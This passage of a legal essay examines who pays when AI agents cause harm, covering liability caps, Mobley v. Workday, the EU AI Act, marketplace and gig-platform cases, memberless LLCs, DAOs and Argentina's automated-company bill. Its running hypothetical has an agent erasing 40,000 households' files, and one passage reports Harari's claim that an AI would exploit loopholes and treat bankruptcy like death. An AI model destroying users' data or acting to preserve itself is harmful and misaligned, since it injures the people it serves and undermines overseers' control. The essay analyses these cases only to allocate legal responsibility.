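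The reseller might have asked the subsidiary for an unlimited indemnity. That would raise its claim from $3 million to $20 million, but the subsidiary would still have only $1 million, so the reseller would still lose $19 million. If a trustee had also collected $2.6 million from the parent, the reseller could receive $3.6 million instead of $3 million, so the unlimited indemnity is worth at most an extra $600,000. A reseller that understood this would ask for a guarantee from the parent, or for proof of insurance that covers AI agents, since some insurers have begun to exclude them.

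Traynor's reasoning about dealers works well if the reseller has enough money. In the earlier example, a $150,000 precaution cut the yearly chance of the erasure from 2% to 1%. That precaution would save a reseller with $19 million to lose an average of $190,000 a year, so the reseller would gain by paying the subsidiary to take it. But a reseller that earns a margin of $600,000 a year is unlikely to have $19 million. If it had $2 million to lose, the precaution would save it only about $20,000 a year. After the erasure, the households would share the reseller's $2 million and the subsidiary's $1 million, or $75 each.

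Contract liability gives the parent even less reason to act. If a trustee would always collect the $2.6 million, the parent would expect to pay $52,000 a year without the precaution and $26,000 with it. The $26,000 saving is far below $150,000, even though the parent is best placed to change how the agent handles deletions.

The households may also find it hard to bring their claims. Few lawyers would take a single $500 case. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that federal law protects arbitration clauses that forbid consumers to combine their claims. If the reseller copied OpenAI's clause, an arbitration company would sort similar claims filed by the same lawyers into batches of up to 50, so 40,000 households would need at least 800 arbitrations.

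### People who never signed

The liability caps in the contracts between the parent, the subsidiary and the reseller do not bind the households, who signed none of those contracts. Two companies can agree which of them will finally bear a loss, but they cannot cancel a third party's right to sue. The households therefore keep any tort claim they have against the parent, for the full $20 million.

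An indemnity could still shift that loss to the reseller. If the reseller had promised to cover the parent, the parent could pay the households and then claim the money from the reseller. The reseller, a small company that never controlled the agent, might then go bankrupt reimbursing the large company that did. Some proposed laws would void such indemnities.

Companies further up the chain can also try to use the contract that the households did sign to protect themselves. Anthropic's liability limits also cover its "affiliates and licensors", and ConductAtlas quotes similar wording from OpenAI's consumer terms. The reseller's terms could likewise extend its $100 cap to every company that supplied the agent. Shipping lawyers call this a Himalaya clause, after a cruise ship. In the 1950s a passenger fell from the ship's gangway. Her ticket's terms barred her from suing the shipping company,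 so she sued the captain, and the court allowed the claim. Shipping companies responded by extending their contracts' protection to staff and contractors. Whether such a clause would bind the households depends on how clearly it covered the parent company and how far local consumer law permits it.

An AI company's customers tend to have a claim with a low cap, set by the company's terms. The cap does not apply to people who never agreed to those terms, such as the drivers in the PocketOS deletion who arrived to collect cars and found that their bookings had disappeared. But a driver who loses only money may have no claim in negligence.

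### *Mobley v. Workday*

Discrimination law gives some people outside these contracts a stronger claim. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but none of the employers.

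Federal discrimination statutes cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, a person or company acting on the employer's behalf. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court rejected a theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin wrote that the software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" and did more than apply the employers' criteria. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the plaintiff, Mobley, argue that the software put protected groups at a disadvantage.

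Lawyers usually use agency law to hold a principal liable for what its agent did, but Mobley used it to sue the agent, a vendor that serves thousands of employers. One lawsuit could therefore challenge software that would otherwise require a separate case against each employer.

The theory fits awkwardly with ordinary agency law, under which an agent works subject to its principal's control, because an employer cannot see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang answers that employers still have the right to control the service, even if they seldom use it, because they can switch off features, overrule individual results or end the contract. This is a fair reading of agency law, but most software buyers can cancel a contract or turn off a feature, so control alone would make almost all vendors agents. Chang therefore relies on a second test, based on how much weight the software has in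 the decision. A vendor that scores applicants would be an agent, while one that only stores their applications would not.

OpenAI's and Cognition's agreements both describe the parties as independent contractors, but Chang points out that under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, courts look at the actual relationship instead of the label.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a preliminary nationwide group action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) says the bar for this step is low. Workday has also argued that the federal age law does not protect applicants from unintentional discrimination, and two federal appeals courts have agreed, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Judge Lin did not accept the argument, and Workday asked in March 2026 to appeal immediately. Law360's *Workday Can't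 Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* describes a later ruling that let applicants add claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there.

More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on November 10, 2026 to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants. Workday says employers make the decisions and that each one chooses which features to switch on. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison could suggest the software made little difference, but it also shows how hard it is for applicants to know whether software screened them. Judge Lin will hear both requests on March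 9, 2027. No court has decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its software discriminated.

The route to liability in Mobley depends on statutes that name agents, so the 40,000 households cannot use it. For AI agents that screen tenants, borrowers or job applicants, a legislature could use the same wording to make a vendor liable to people it has no contract with.

### Rebranding under the EU AI Act

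The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, on its *provider*. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. It must manage the system's risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and check that the system complies with the Act before selling it.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a reseller or any other company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If the company only rebrands the system, the Act lets the companies involved allocate the provider's duties differently by contract.

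The original maker then stops being the provider of that system. It must still supply the information, technical access and help that the new provider reasonably needs, unless the maker had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that makes a general-purpose model keeps its separate duties for the model.

In *Vandermark* the court made the dealer responsible alongside the manufacturer, whereas Article 25 largely shifts responsibility from one company to another. That shift makes sense when the new company has redesigned the system, but less sense when a small reseller has only changed the logo, because the original maker still knows the most about the system and may be the only company able to fix it.

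These duties were to apply from August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them until December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and until August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules.

Article 25 allocates regulatory duties and gives injured people no right to damages. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Victims still need a claim under product liability or national tort law, although a breach may help them prove their case. An agent that manages files on home computers would probably not count as high-risk, so the reseller could put its own brand on it without becoming the provider. Even if Article 25 did apply, any fine would go to public authorities and leave the reseller with less money to pay the households.

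## Online marketplaces and gig platforms that deny being the seller or employer

The online marketplace in the running example keeps $400,000 a year, a tenth of what the households pay for the agent. After the erasure, the marketplace would probably say that it only introduced the two sides and that the reseller sold the agent.

Amazon and Uber write the standard contracts that people must accept to use their platforms. They collect the customer's money, keep a share, pass on the rest, and can remove a seller or driver. But Amazon says that outside businesses sell many of the goods on its website, and Uber has said that self-employed drivers provide the rides. If a court accepts these arguments, the injured buyer or unpaid driver must seek payment from someone else, who may have little money.

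### Four injuries, one defendant

*Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc* (2019), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, describes how these sales worked. The outside business, or vendor, chose the product and its price, but could not charge more on Amazon than elsewhere. Amazon designed the listing, took the payment and kept a commission, typically 7% to 15%. Vendors could contact customers about their orders only through Amazon, and had to indemnify Amazon against any claim. Some vendors also paid Amazon to store and ship their goods, through a service called Fulfillment by Amazon.

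Four injured families tried to hold Amazon strictly liable for products that vendors had sold in this way.

| Case | Injury | Vendor | Did Amazon store and ship the product? | Could Amazon be strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (Third Circuit, 2019) | A dog collar broke, and the leash recoiled and blinded a woman in one eye | The Furry Gang, which nobody could find | No | Yes, but the court later vacated the ruling |
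| *Bolger* (California Court of Appeal, 2020) | A laptop battery exploded and burned the buyer | A Hong Kong company using another name, which never answered the lawsuit | Yes | Yes |
| *Loomis* (California Court of Appeal, 2021) | A hoverboard caught fire and burned the buyer | A business in China | No | Yes |
| *McMillan* (Texas Supreme Court, 2021) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control | A person in China who never answered the lawsuit | Yes | No |

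Pennsylvania limits strict product liability to sellers. Its highest court had earlier held that an auction house was not the seller of a defective tractor. In that case it listed four factors for judges to consider: whether the victim could sue anyone else in the supply chain, whether liability would encourage safety, whether the company could keep defective products off the market better than the consumer could, and whether it could spread the cost through its prices. The Third Circuit decided by two votes to one that all four favoured Heather Oberdorf, whose dog's collar had broken.

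The judges disagreed most about the missing vendor. The dissenting judge, Anthony Scirica, objected that a company's ability to pay is not a good enough reason to hold it liable. The majority replied that Amazon had helped create the problem by letting vendors hide from their customers, which left Amazon as the only company Oberdorf could sue. An Amazon executive admitted that the company generally did nothing to check whether vendors were in good legal standing in their home countries. Amazon also had no process for checking that anyone could sue them.

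Amazon also argued that it could not make products safer because it had no relationship with the manufacturers. The majority answered that Amazon could remove a dangerous product from its site whenever it liked. Scirica thought this would force Amazon into a new kind of business, since it did not undertake to select or police products. The majority replied that a company does not escape strict liability through "a business model that fails to prioritize consumer safety" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

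Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability as publishers of other people's content, gave Amazon some protection. The majority held that it blocked claims about missing warnings in the listing, but not claims about Amazon's part in the sale itself. Section 230 could likewise protect an AI agent store from claims about what it publishes about an agent, but not from claims about its part in selling the agent.

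*Oberdorf* is no longer a precedent. The full court vacated the ruling within weeks to rehear the case, then asked Pennsylvania's highest court to decide the question. The parties settled in 2020 before that court answered.

The California court in *Bolger* relied on the reasoning in *Vandermark*, which made a car dealer liable alongside Ford. It thought it made no difference whether Amazon was called a retailer, distributor or facilitator. Amazon had attracted the buyer, stored the battery, taken the money and shipped the battery in an Amazon package. In *Loomis*, Amazon argued that the hoverboard had never been in its warehouse, but the court held that Amazon could still be strictly liable because of its part in the transaction and its power over vendors. Justice John Wiley added that Amazon would find ways to prevent accidents once it had to pay for them, as Shavell's model would also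 predict for a company that wealthy.

The facts of *McMillan* were close to those of *Bolger*, but a Texas statute defines a seller as someone in the business of distributing a product or otherwise placing it in the stream of commerce. By five votes to two, the Texas Supreme Court read this to cover only businesses that had given up legal ownership of the product. Amazon did not qualify because it had only provided services to the owner. The dissenting judges thought that a company that stores a product and ships it to the buyer places it in the stream of commerce in the ordinary sense of those words.

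The two states differ largely because of who made the rule. California's judges created strict product liability there, and they still decide how far it extends by looking at its purposes. The Texas judges were interpreting a definition written by the legislature. Their approach is more predictable, but it lets a company do nearly everything a shop does and avoid strict liability by never owning the stock. Strict liability is harder to avoid under California's approach, but its limits are less clear because card companies and parcel carriers also help to complete a sale, and courts do not normally hold them liable for defective products.

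Congress has since partly addressed the problem of missing vendors. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of vendors that make at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more in a year. This helps a victim find the vendor, but it doesn't ensure that the vendor can pay damages. The act covers only tangible goods, so it doesn't require marketplaces for AI agents to verify their vendors.

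### The safety commission's ruling

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order companies to recall dangerous products. In 2021 it brought a case against Amazon over children's sleepwear, carbon monoxide detectors and hairdryers that outside vendors had sold through Fulfillment by Amazon.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a distributor to recall a product. The law defines a distributor as a person to whom a product is "delivered or sold for purposes of distribution in commerce" (Arnold & Porter, 2024). It exempts logistics companies, but only if they *solely* receive, hold or transport goods they do not own. In July 2024 the commission decided that Amazon did more than that and was a distributor. Its final order in January 2025 required Amazon to notify and refund buyers (CPSC, *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*).

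Amazon sued the commission two months later. CBS News reports that during the commission's proceedings, Amazon did not dispute that the products were hazardous but said it was only a logistics provider. Amazon also argued that the commission's structure was unconstitutional. Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) reports that the two sides then began settlement talks, and in February the judge gave the commission until April 1, 2026 to file its next brief. No court had yet decided whether the commission was right.

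The commission applied a definition from Congress that depends on what a company does with the goods, so ownership did not decide the matter as it had for the Texas court. But the ruling concerns recalls and refunds of the purchase price, and it would not have compensated a family whose detector failed to sound. The ruling also depends on Amazon having physically handled the products, which a marketplace for downloaded software never does.

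### Whether drivers work for Uber

In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court heard claims by London drivers for the minimum wage and paid holiday. Uber's contracts described the company as a booking agent that took a fee for arranging each trip, and the driver as the one who agreed to carry the passenger.

The court unanimously held that the drivers were Uber's *workers*, a category in British law between employees and the self-employed. Lord Leggatt reasoned that Parliament had created workers' rights to protect people who cannot negotiate their own terms, so it would make little sense to let a company decide who had those rights through a contract it had written itself. The court therefore looked at how the work was done in practice. Uber set the fares and the contract terms. It logged drivers out of the app for a time if they turned down too many trips, and could drop drivers whose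 passengers rated them badly. It also restricted communication between drivers and passengers.

Amazon also restricted communication, which hid the vendor from an injured buyer, while Uber's restriction stopped drivers from building up customers of their own. Uber's control over fares counted against it, but the *Oberdorf* majority treated Amazon as a seller even though its vendors set their own prices.

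*Aslam* was about what Uber owed its drivers, so it does little to help an injured passenger. A High Court ruling later in 2021 was more helpful, because it held that London's licensing law requires a company like Uber to contract directly with passengers. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court decided that the law in the rest of England and Wales does not require this. Whether a passenger has a contractual claim against the platform may therefore depend on where the company holds its licence.

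California made it easier for people to prove that they were employees. Under its *ABC test*, which its Supreme Court adopted in 2018 and a statute extended from 2020, a company that says a worker is a contractor has to prove three things:

- The worker is free from the company's control.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

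Uber would struggle most with the second of these, because it would have to show that driving passengers is not its usual business. Giving drivers more freedom does not help with that, though it might help with the first. In 2020 Uber began letting some drivers in California set their own fares, but it withdrew the feature the next year, after voters had exempted app-based drivers from the test. This suggests that at least some of Uber's control over drivers was a choice it could change when the law gave it a reason to.

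The exemption came from Proposition 22, which voters approved in November 2020 after Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others spent about $200 million supporting it. Drivers count as contractors if the company does not fix their hours, make them accept particular jobs or stop them working for competitors. In return, companies must guarantee 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a job and completing it. California's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

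Proposition 22 classifies a driver who meets its conditions as neither an employee nor an agent of the company. That may make it harder for a pedestrian hit by a driver to hold the company liable, because vicarious liability usually depends on one of those relationships. However, California requires $1 million of liability insurance while a driver is carrying out a ride, and it pays whether the driver is an employee or a contractor.

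### The EU's presumption of employment

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, a person is presumed to be an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Authorities must look mainly at how the work is done, including any use of software to manage it, whatever the contract says.

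This helps workers because the platform holds most of the records. But each country applies its own definition of direction and control, so the same courier could be an employee in one country and self-employed in another. The presumption does not automatically apply to tax, criminal or social security cases. For contracts already running on December 2, 2026, it covers only the period from that date.

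The directive also makes platforms responsible for their automated management systems, regardless of who wrote the software. Platforms must explain how these systems affect workers, and only a human may suspend or dismiss someone. Breaching similar duties can already be expensive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

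Most governments missed the December 2, 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had done it. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, gives the final number as four: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

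On deadline day the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delays over a directive on whistleblowers. But *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some of the remaining countries will take the opportunity to weaken their existing labour laws when they pass the new law.

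### Subcontractors and freight brokers

A platform can also put a subcontractor between itself and the people who do the work. Couriers, for example, may then have proper employment contracts, but with a small company the platform does not own. The presumption of employment covers the relationship between a courier and the platform, so it does not easily apply to a courier whose only contract is with a subcontractor.

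Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions on platforms, found that a shift from direct employment to subcontracting at German delivery companies had made many couriers' work more precarious. *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices* describes subcontracting as the dominant model in German ride-hailing and in food and grocery delivery.

Under Article 3 of the Platform Work Directive, people who work through a subcontractor must have the same protection as people who contract with the platform directly. Governments must create ways to ensure this, including joint and several liability "where appropriate". Such liability could let couriers collect unpaid wages from the platform when the subcontractor has no money, but "where appropriate" leaves each government free to choose something weaker. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, wants to go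 further and make platforms employ food couriers themselves. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support such a ban on subcontracting.

Neither measure would directly help a pedestrian whom a courier injures. In the United States, Amazon delivers many parcels through small companies that employ the drivers. Amazon's software plans the routes, and the vans carry its name. In 2024 a jury in Georgia awarded $16.2 million after one of these vans ran over an eight-year-old boy, and assigned most of the fault to Amazon. The verdict does not bind other courts, but it shows that an injured stranger can sometimes hold the larger company liable because it controls the work, even if it does not employ the driver.

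American freight brokers have less control over the trucking companies they use than Amazon has over its delivery companies. A broker finds a trucking company to carry a customer's goods and keeps the difference between what the customer pays and what the trucking company charges. Brokers don't own the trucks or employ the drivers. About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of the country's freight.

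A truck hit Shawn Montgomery's parked vehicle in Illinois, and Montgomery lost a leg. The driver worked for Caribe Transport, a trucking company that the broker C.H. Robinson had chosen. Montgomery alleged that federal regulators had given Caribe only a "conditional" safety rating, partly because of problems with its crash rate and driver checks, and that C.H. Robinson was therefore careless to hire it. C.H. Robinson replied that a federal law deregulating trucking blocked such claims.

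The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* on May 14, 2026. The law lets states keep their safety rules "with respect to motor vehicles", and the Court held that a duty to choose a trucking company carefully is such a rule. The Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless, which Montgomery still had to prove in the lower courts.

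Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed but thought the case was close. Congress requires trucking companies, but not brokers, to carry insurance, which suggests that it did not expect accident victims to sue brokers. Brokers may also find it hard to compare truckers' safety. But federal regulators set no real safety standards for how brokers choose trucking companies, so without these lawsuits little would stop a broker from hiring the cheapest company even if it had a bad safety record. Kavanaugh expected brokers who asked reasonable questions and hired reputable companies to win most cases, though they would still have legal and insurance costs.

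Unlike the Amazon claims, a negligent-selection claim does not require the victim to show that the broker was a seller or employer, so a contract that calls the broker a go-between does not defeat it. But the victim must prove that the broker chose badly. The broker pays nothing if a trucking company with a good record and a small insurance policy has one terrible accident.

### A marketplace for AI agents

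Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, added a section for AI agents to its software marketplace in July 2025. Its 2025 service terms describe the marketplace as a venue and make the outside company the seller of record. AWS is not a party to the seller's terms with the customer, and it disclaims responsibility for the quality and safety of what outside companies offer. Amazon made much the same defence in the dog-collar case.

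| What courts have considered | In the earlier cases | On AWS's marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the seller or worker | Amazon could remove any listing; Uber disciplined drivers | AWS reviews listings and can remove them |
| Price | Uber set fares; vendors on Amazon mostly set their own prices | The seller sets the price |
| Payment | Amazon and Uber collected the money and kept a share | AWS bills the customer and usually keeps about 3% on software sold as an online service |
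| Ability to prevent harm | Amazon could withdraw a product; a broker could avoid a trucker with a bad record | AWS can withdraw an agent, and may be able to stop one that runs on its servers |
| Whether the victim can sue anyone else | Vendors had disappeared or were abroad | Depends on the seller, though AWS needs its bank details to pay it |

On these facts, a California court could treat AWS much as the court in *Loomis* treated Amazon. AWS never held a physical product, but that would not be decisive, because Amazon never held the hoverboard either. The Texas test depends on title, so it is harder to apply to software, which companies normally license while keeping the title. The test was meant to separate shops from companies that only help them. A marketplace would not be a seller under it, but a reseller that passes on software licences might not be one either.

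The households in the running example face other difficulties. All four Amazon cases involved physical objects and bodily injuries, and the *Oberdorf* majority expressly limited its ruling to physical products. The households lost files, and courts may decide that an agent is not a product or that the loss is purely financial. The majority also held Amazon responsible mainly because it had hidden the missing vendor, but the households know who their reseller is. If the reseller merely lacks money, the marketplace can say that it hid nobody. The EU has a separate product liability rule for platforms that appear to consumers to be the supplier.

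A claim like Montgomery's would avoid the question of who sold the agent. If the marketplace had received 200 complaints about deleted files before the erasure and kept recommending the agent, the households could argue that it was careless in the same way as a broker who ignores a bad safety rating. However, the Supreme Court described negligent hiring as a duty that applies to work carrying a risk of physical harm, so erased files may fall outside it. A marketplace also differs from a broker in that it usually lets the customer choose. The comparison is closer if the marketplace receives a task and assigns it to an agent automatically. Because no regulator publishes safety ratings for AI agents, it would also be harder to prove what the marketplace should have known.

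The cases about drivers and couriers are a weaker guide. They concern what a platform owes to the people who work for it, and software cannot claim wages or holidays. Software also cannot be an independent contractor, because it has no legal personality. It has no money either, so a marketplace that called an agent a contractor would not identify anyone who could pay. The closest equivalent to the driver is the company that lists the agent, which is usually a business selling its own product. *Aslam* is still relevant because the court refused to let the platform's own contract settle what the platform does.

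Holding the marketplace liable could change its behaviour even though it did not build the agent. If it had to cover the whole $20 million and could recover nothing from the others, the 2% yearly chance of an erasure would cost it an average of $400,000 a year, which is its entire commission. The $150,000 precaution would halve that cost. The marketplace could refuse to list the agent until the subsidiary took the precaution, and even if the marketplace paid for it, it would save a net $50,000 a year. This assumes that the marketplace knows about the danger, which is realistic for a store that tests its few hundred agents, but much less so for one with a million. A large store might instead raise its fees for everyone or accept only sellers with good insurance, which could make it hard for small developers to sell safe agents.

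## Companies run by AI agents and agents with no traceable owner

Every company in the running example so far has had an owner. Even if the subsidiary could not pay, the households knew that a parent company owned it. Some lawyers think American law already allows a company to have no owner and to let software make its decisions.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has made this argument in a series of articles since 2014. It relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are its "members". A Delaware corporation must have human directors, but LLC laws generally let the members arrange management as they like, in a contract known as the operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

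1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever a particular algorithm decides.
3. The agreement also says that the LLC will continue if it has no members.
4. The person withdraws.

The LLC is still a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Although the algorithm has no legal personhood of its own, its decisions now count as the company's.

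The third step is the weakest. Under the uniform statute that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override this rule because it is not on the statute's list of rules that such agreements cannot change. But the statute defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear what binds the company once it has no members. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued in 2018 that courts would not read the statutes as Bayern does. For states that require an LLC to have a member, Bayern suggests forming two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then withdrawing from both.

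No court appears to have ruled on either version. A judge would probably look for a reason to reject them, since no legislature intended to create ownerless companies. But a company whose human member never overrules the algorithm would be nearly the same, without relying on a novel legal argument.

In the running example, the parent could replace its subsidiary with an LLC that has no members. It would lend the LLC $1 million and license the agent to it for the same $2.6 million a year. The parent would lose little by giving up its right to dividends, because it already takes the profit as a licence fee. The households could no longer ask a court to pierce the veil in the usual way, because the parent would not own the LLC, though some courts treat a person who controls a company as its owner. As a creditor, the parent would also share the LLC's last $1 million with the households, who would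 get $23.81 each instead of $25. If the loan were secured on the LLC's assets, the parent could take the full $1 million, unless a court treated the loan as an investment.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, largely agreed with Bayern about the law and found the result alarming. In a 2018 article, LoPucki predicted that companies controlled by algorithms would do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. The algorithm would trade under the company's name, so customers and suppliers need not know that no human was in charge. LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop this, because companies can easily move their registration and many places compete for the fees.

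Governments also often don't know who controls the companies they register. *How to Count AIs* notes that the document that creates a Delaware LLC has to include little more than the name and address of a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company. A 2021 US law would have made most small companies report their owners to the Treasury, but since March 2025 the Treasury has exempted all companies formed in the United States.

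### The Ooki and Lido rulings

Some blockchain projects tried to avoid liability by not forming a company. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that runs software on a blockchain (a ledger shared among many computers) and makes decisions by a vote of its token holders.

In 2021 the founders of bZx, a cryptocurrency trading service, moved control of it from their LLC to a DAO. One founder told users that when regulators asked the project to comply, the founders could do nothing because they had given it all to the community. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, fined the founders and their LLC $250,000 in 2022. It also sued the DAO, by then named Ooki, for offering leveraged trades illegally.

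The commission delivered the lawsuit through the help box on Ooki's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick had the commission serve the two founders as well, since they held tokens. In December 2022 he ruled that Ooki was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose, and that it could be sued under California law. Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki, and in June 2023 Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

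That penalty did not compensate users. In November 2021 a hacker had tricked one of the service's developers and stolen about $55 million through the service. Some of the people who lost money sued, and in March 2023 another California judge let them argue that the DAO was a general partnership, in which every partner is liable for all the debts, and that its token holders were the partners.

Lido, a DAO, runs a service that pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido's tokens and sued the DAO and four investment firms that had bought tokens from it. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Lido's argument that it was not an entity that could be sued. He held that, on the facts Samuels alleged, Lido was a general partnership, and three of the firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, could be partners because they had taken part in running it. He dismissed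 the claim against the fourth firm because Samuels had not alleged that it did more than invest. He was ruling only on whether the case could continue and did not decide who had to pay.

The founders of a DAO that forms no company therefore take a large risk, because they give up limited liability. If a DAO had supplied the agent that erased the households' files, and a court treated it as a partnership, the households could try to collect the full $20 million from any partner they could find. Wyoming and Tennessee now let DAOs register as companies. Registration gives victims a legal entity to sue, but it also protects the token holders' personal money.

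These cases all involved people who voted or managed. In November 2024, a federal appeals court considered software that nobody could control. The developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, had permanently given up the power to change some of its code. The court held that the US Treasury could not use its sanctions powers against that code, because nobody could own it. If someone released an AI agent in the same way, with its own funds and no way to stop it, victims would have no partners to sue and would have to show that the person who released it had been careless.

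### Argentina's automated companies

On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would explicitly allow companies run by AI. The bill, from deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger, would replace the 1972 companies law. Human shareholders would be optional, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

Article 14 of the bill requires an automated company to state in its charter that it is automated and to include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for harm that its AI agents cause. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, written by three academics who support AI-run companies, argues that the naming rule labels these companies but does not restrain them. The academics object that the bill does not require companies to disclose their ultimate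 human owners and has no register linking agents to companies. A victim might therefore be unable to work out which company to sue.

The bill also covers DAOs recorded on a blockchain. According to legal analyses that The Next Web cites, a DAO would need a human legal representative to sign documents, and a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. The human promoter who sets up the DAO would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. That liability would probably cover the DAO's first contract for computing power, but not the harm if its agent erases people's files five years later. A director who configures or supervises an AI system would still be answerable for what it does, but this rule only helps if the company has such a director.

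President Javier Milei defended the plan in the Financial Times, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it there days later. Harari argued that company law needs a clearly accountable human. He said an AI cannot go to prison, might be very good at finding loopholes, and with legal personhood would have a master key to the financial and political system. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early company with limited liability. Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and later ruled the region as a private empire.

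Milei replied to Harari on June 18 in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, it is even more important for each to have identifiable assets that victims can claim. He noted that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron. He also thought Harari had contradicted himself by saying that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy because it would be like death to it. Milei argued that such an AI would have more to lose than a human executive facing prison, and would probably be more careful. He added that the Dutch East India Company was dangerous because the state had given it an army and the power to govern.

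Milei is right that a claim against a company with money is better than a claim against nobody. But under ordinary law, victims of an agent can often sue the person or company that runs it, so the bill could leave them with a defendant that has less money. His bankruptcy argument is subject to the judgment-proof problem, because even an AI that tried to avoid bankruptcy would have no reason to limit harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt its company. Whether an AI would try to keep its company in business at all depends on how its developer trained it.

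### The August change

Sturzenegger told senators in June that there was no reason to expect these companies to be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until a Senate committee took it up again on August 11.

On August 19 Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the government was backing away from allowing automated companies with no human participation. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that every automated company would need a responsible person, because witnesses had objected that nobody might answer for a disaster. Bullrich spoke of human control, but she also said that the management body should include at least one *persona jurídica* (a legal entity such as a company) with enough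 expertise to control automated systems. On that wording, one company could be the responsible person for another.

The details of the companies bill were still being negotiated on August 29, according to *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026). The Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September, and no vote appears to have followed. Milei called a special session of Congress for December, which can debate only the matters on an official list. The companies bill is not among the 11 matters listed in *El Gobierno convocó al Congreso a sesiones extraordinarias durante todo diciembre* (Diario Panorama, 2026). A separate proposal on the lower house's website, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados), would combine automated companies with rules for identifying their real owners.

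### The A-corp

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, the academics who criticised Article 14, propose a new kind of company in *How to Count AIs*. Humans would own this algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owned it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

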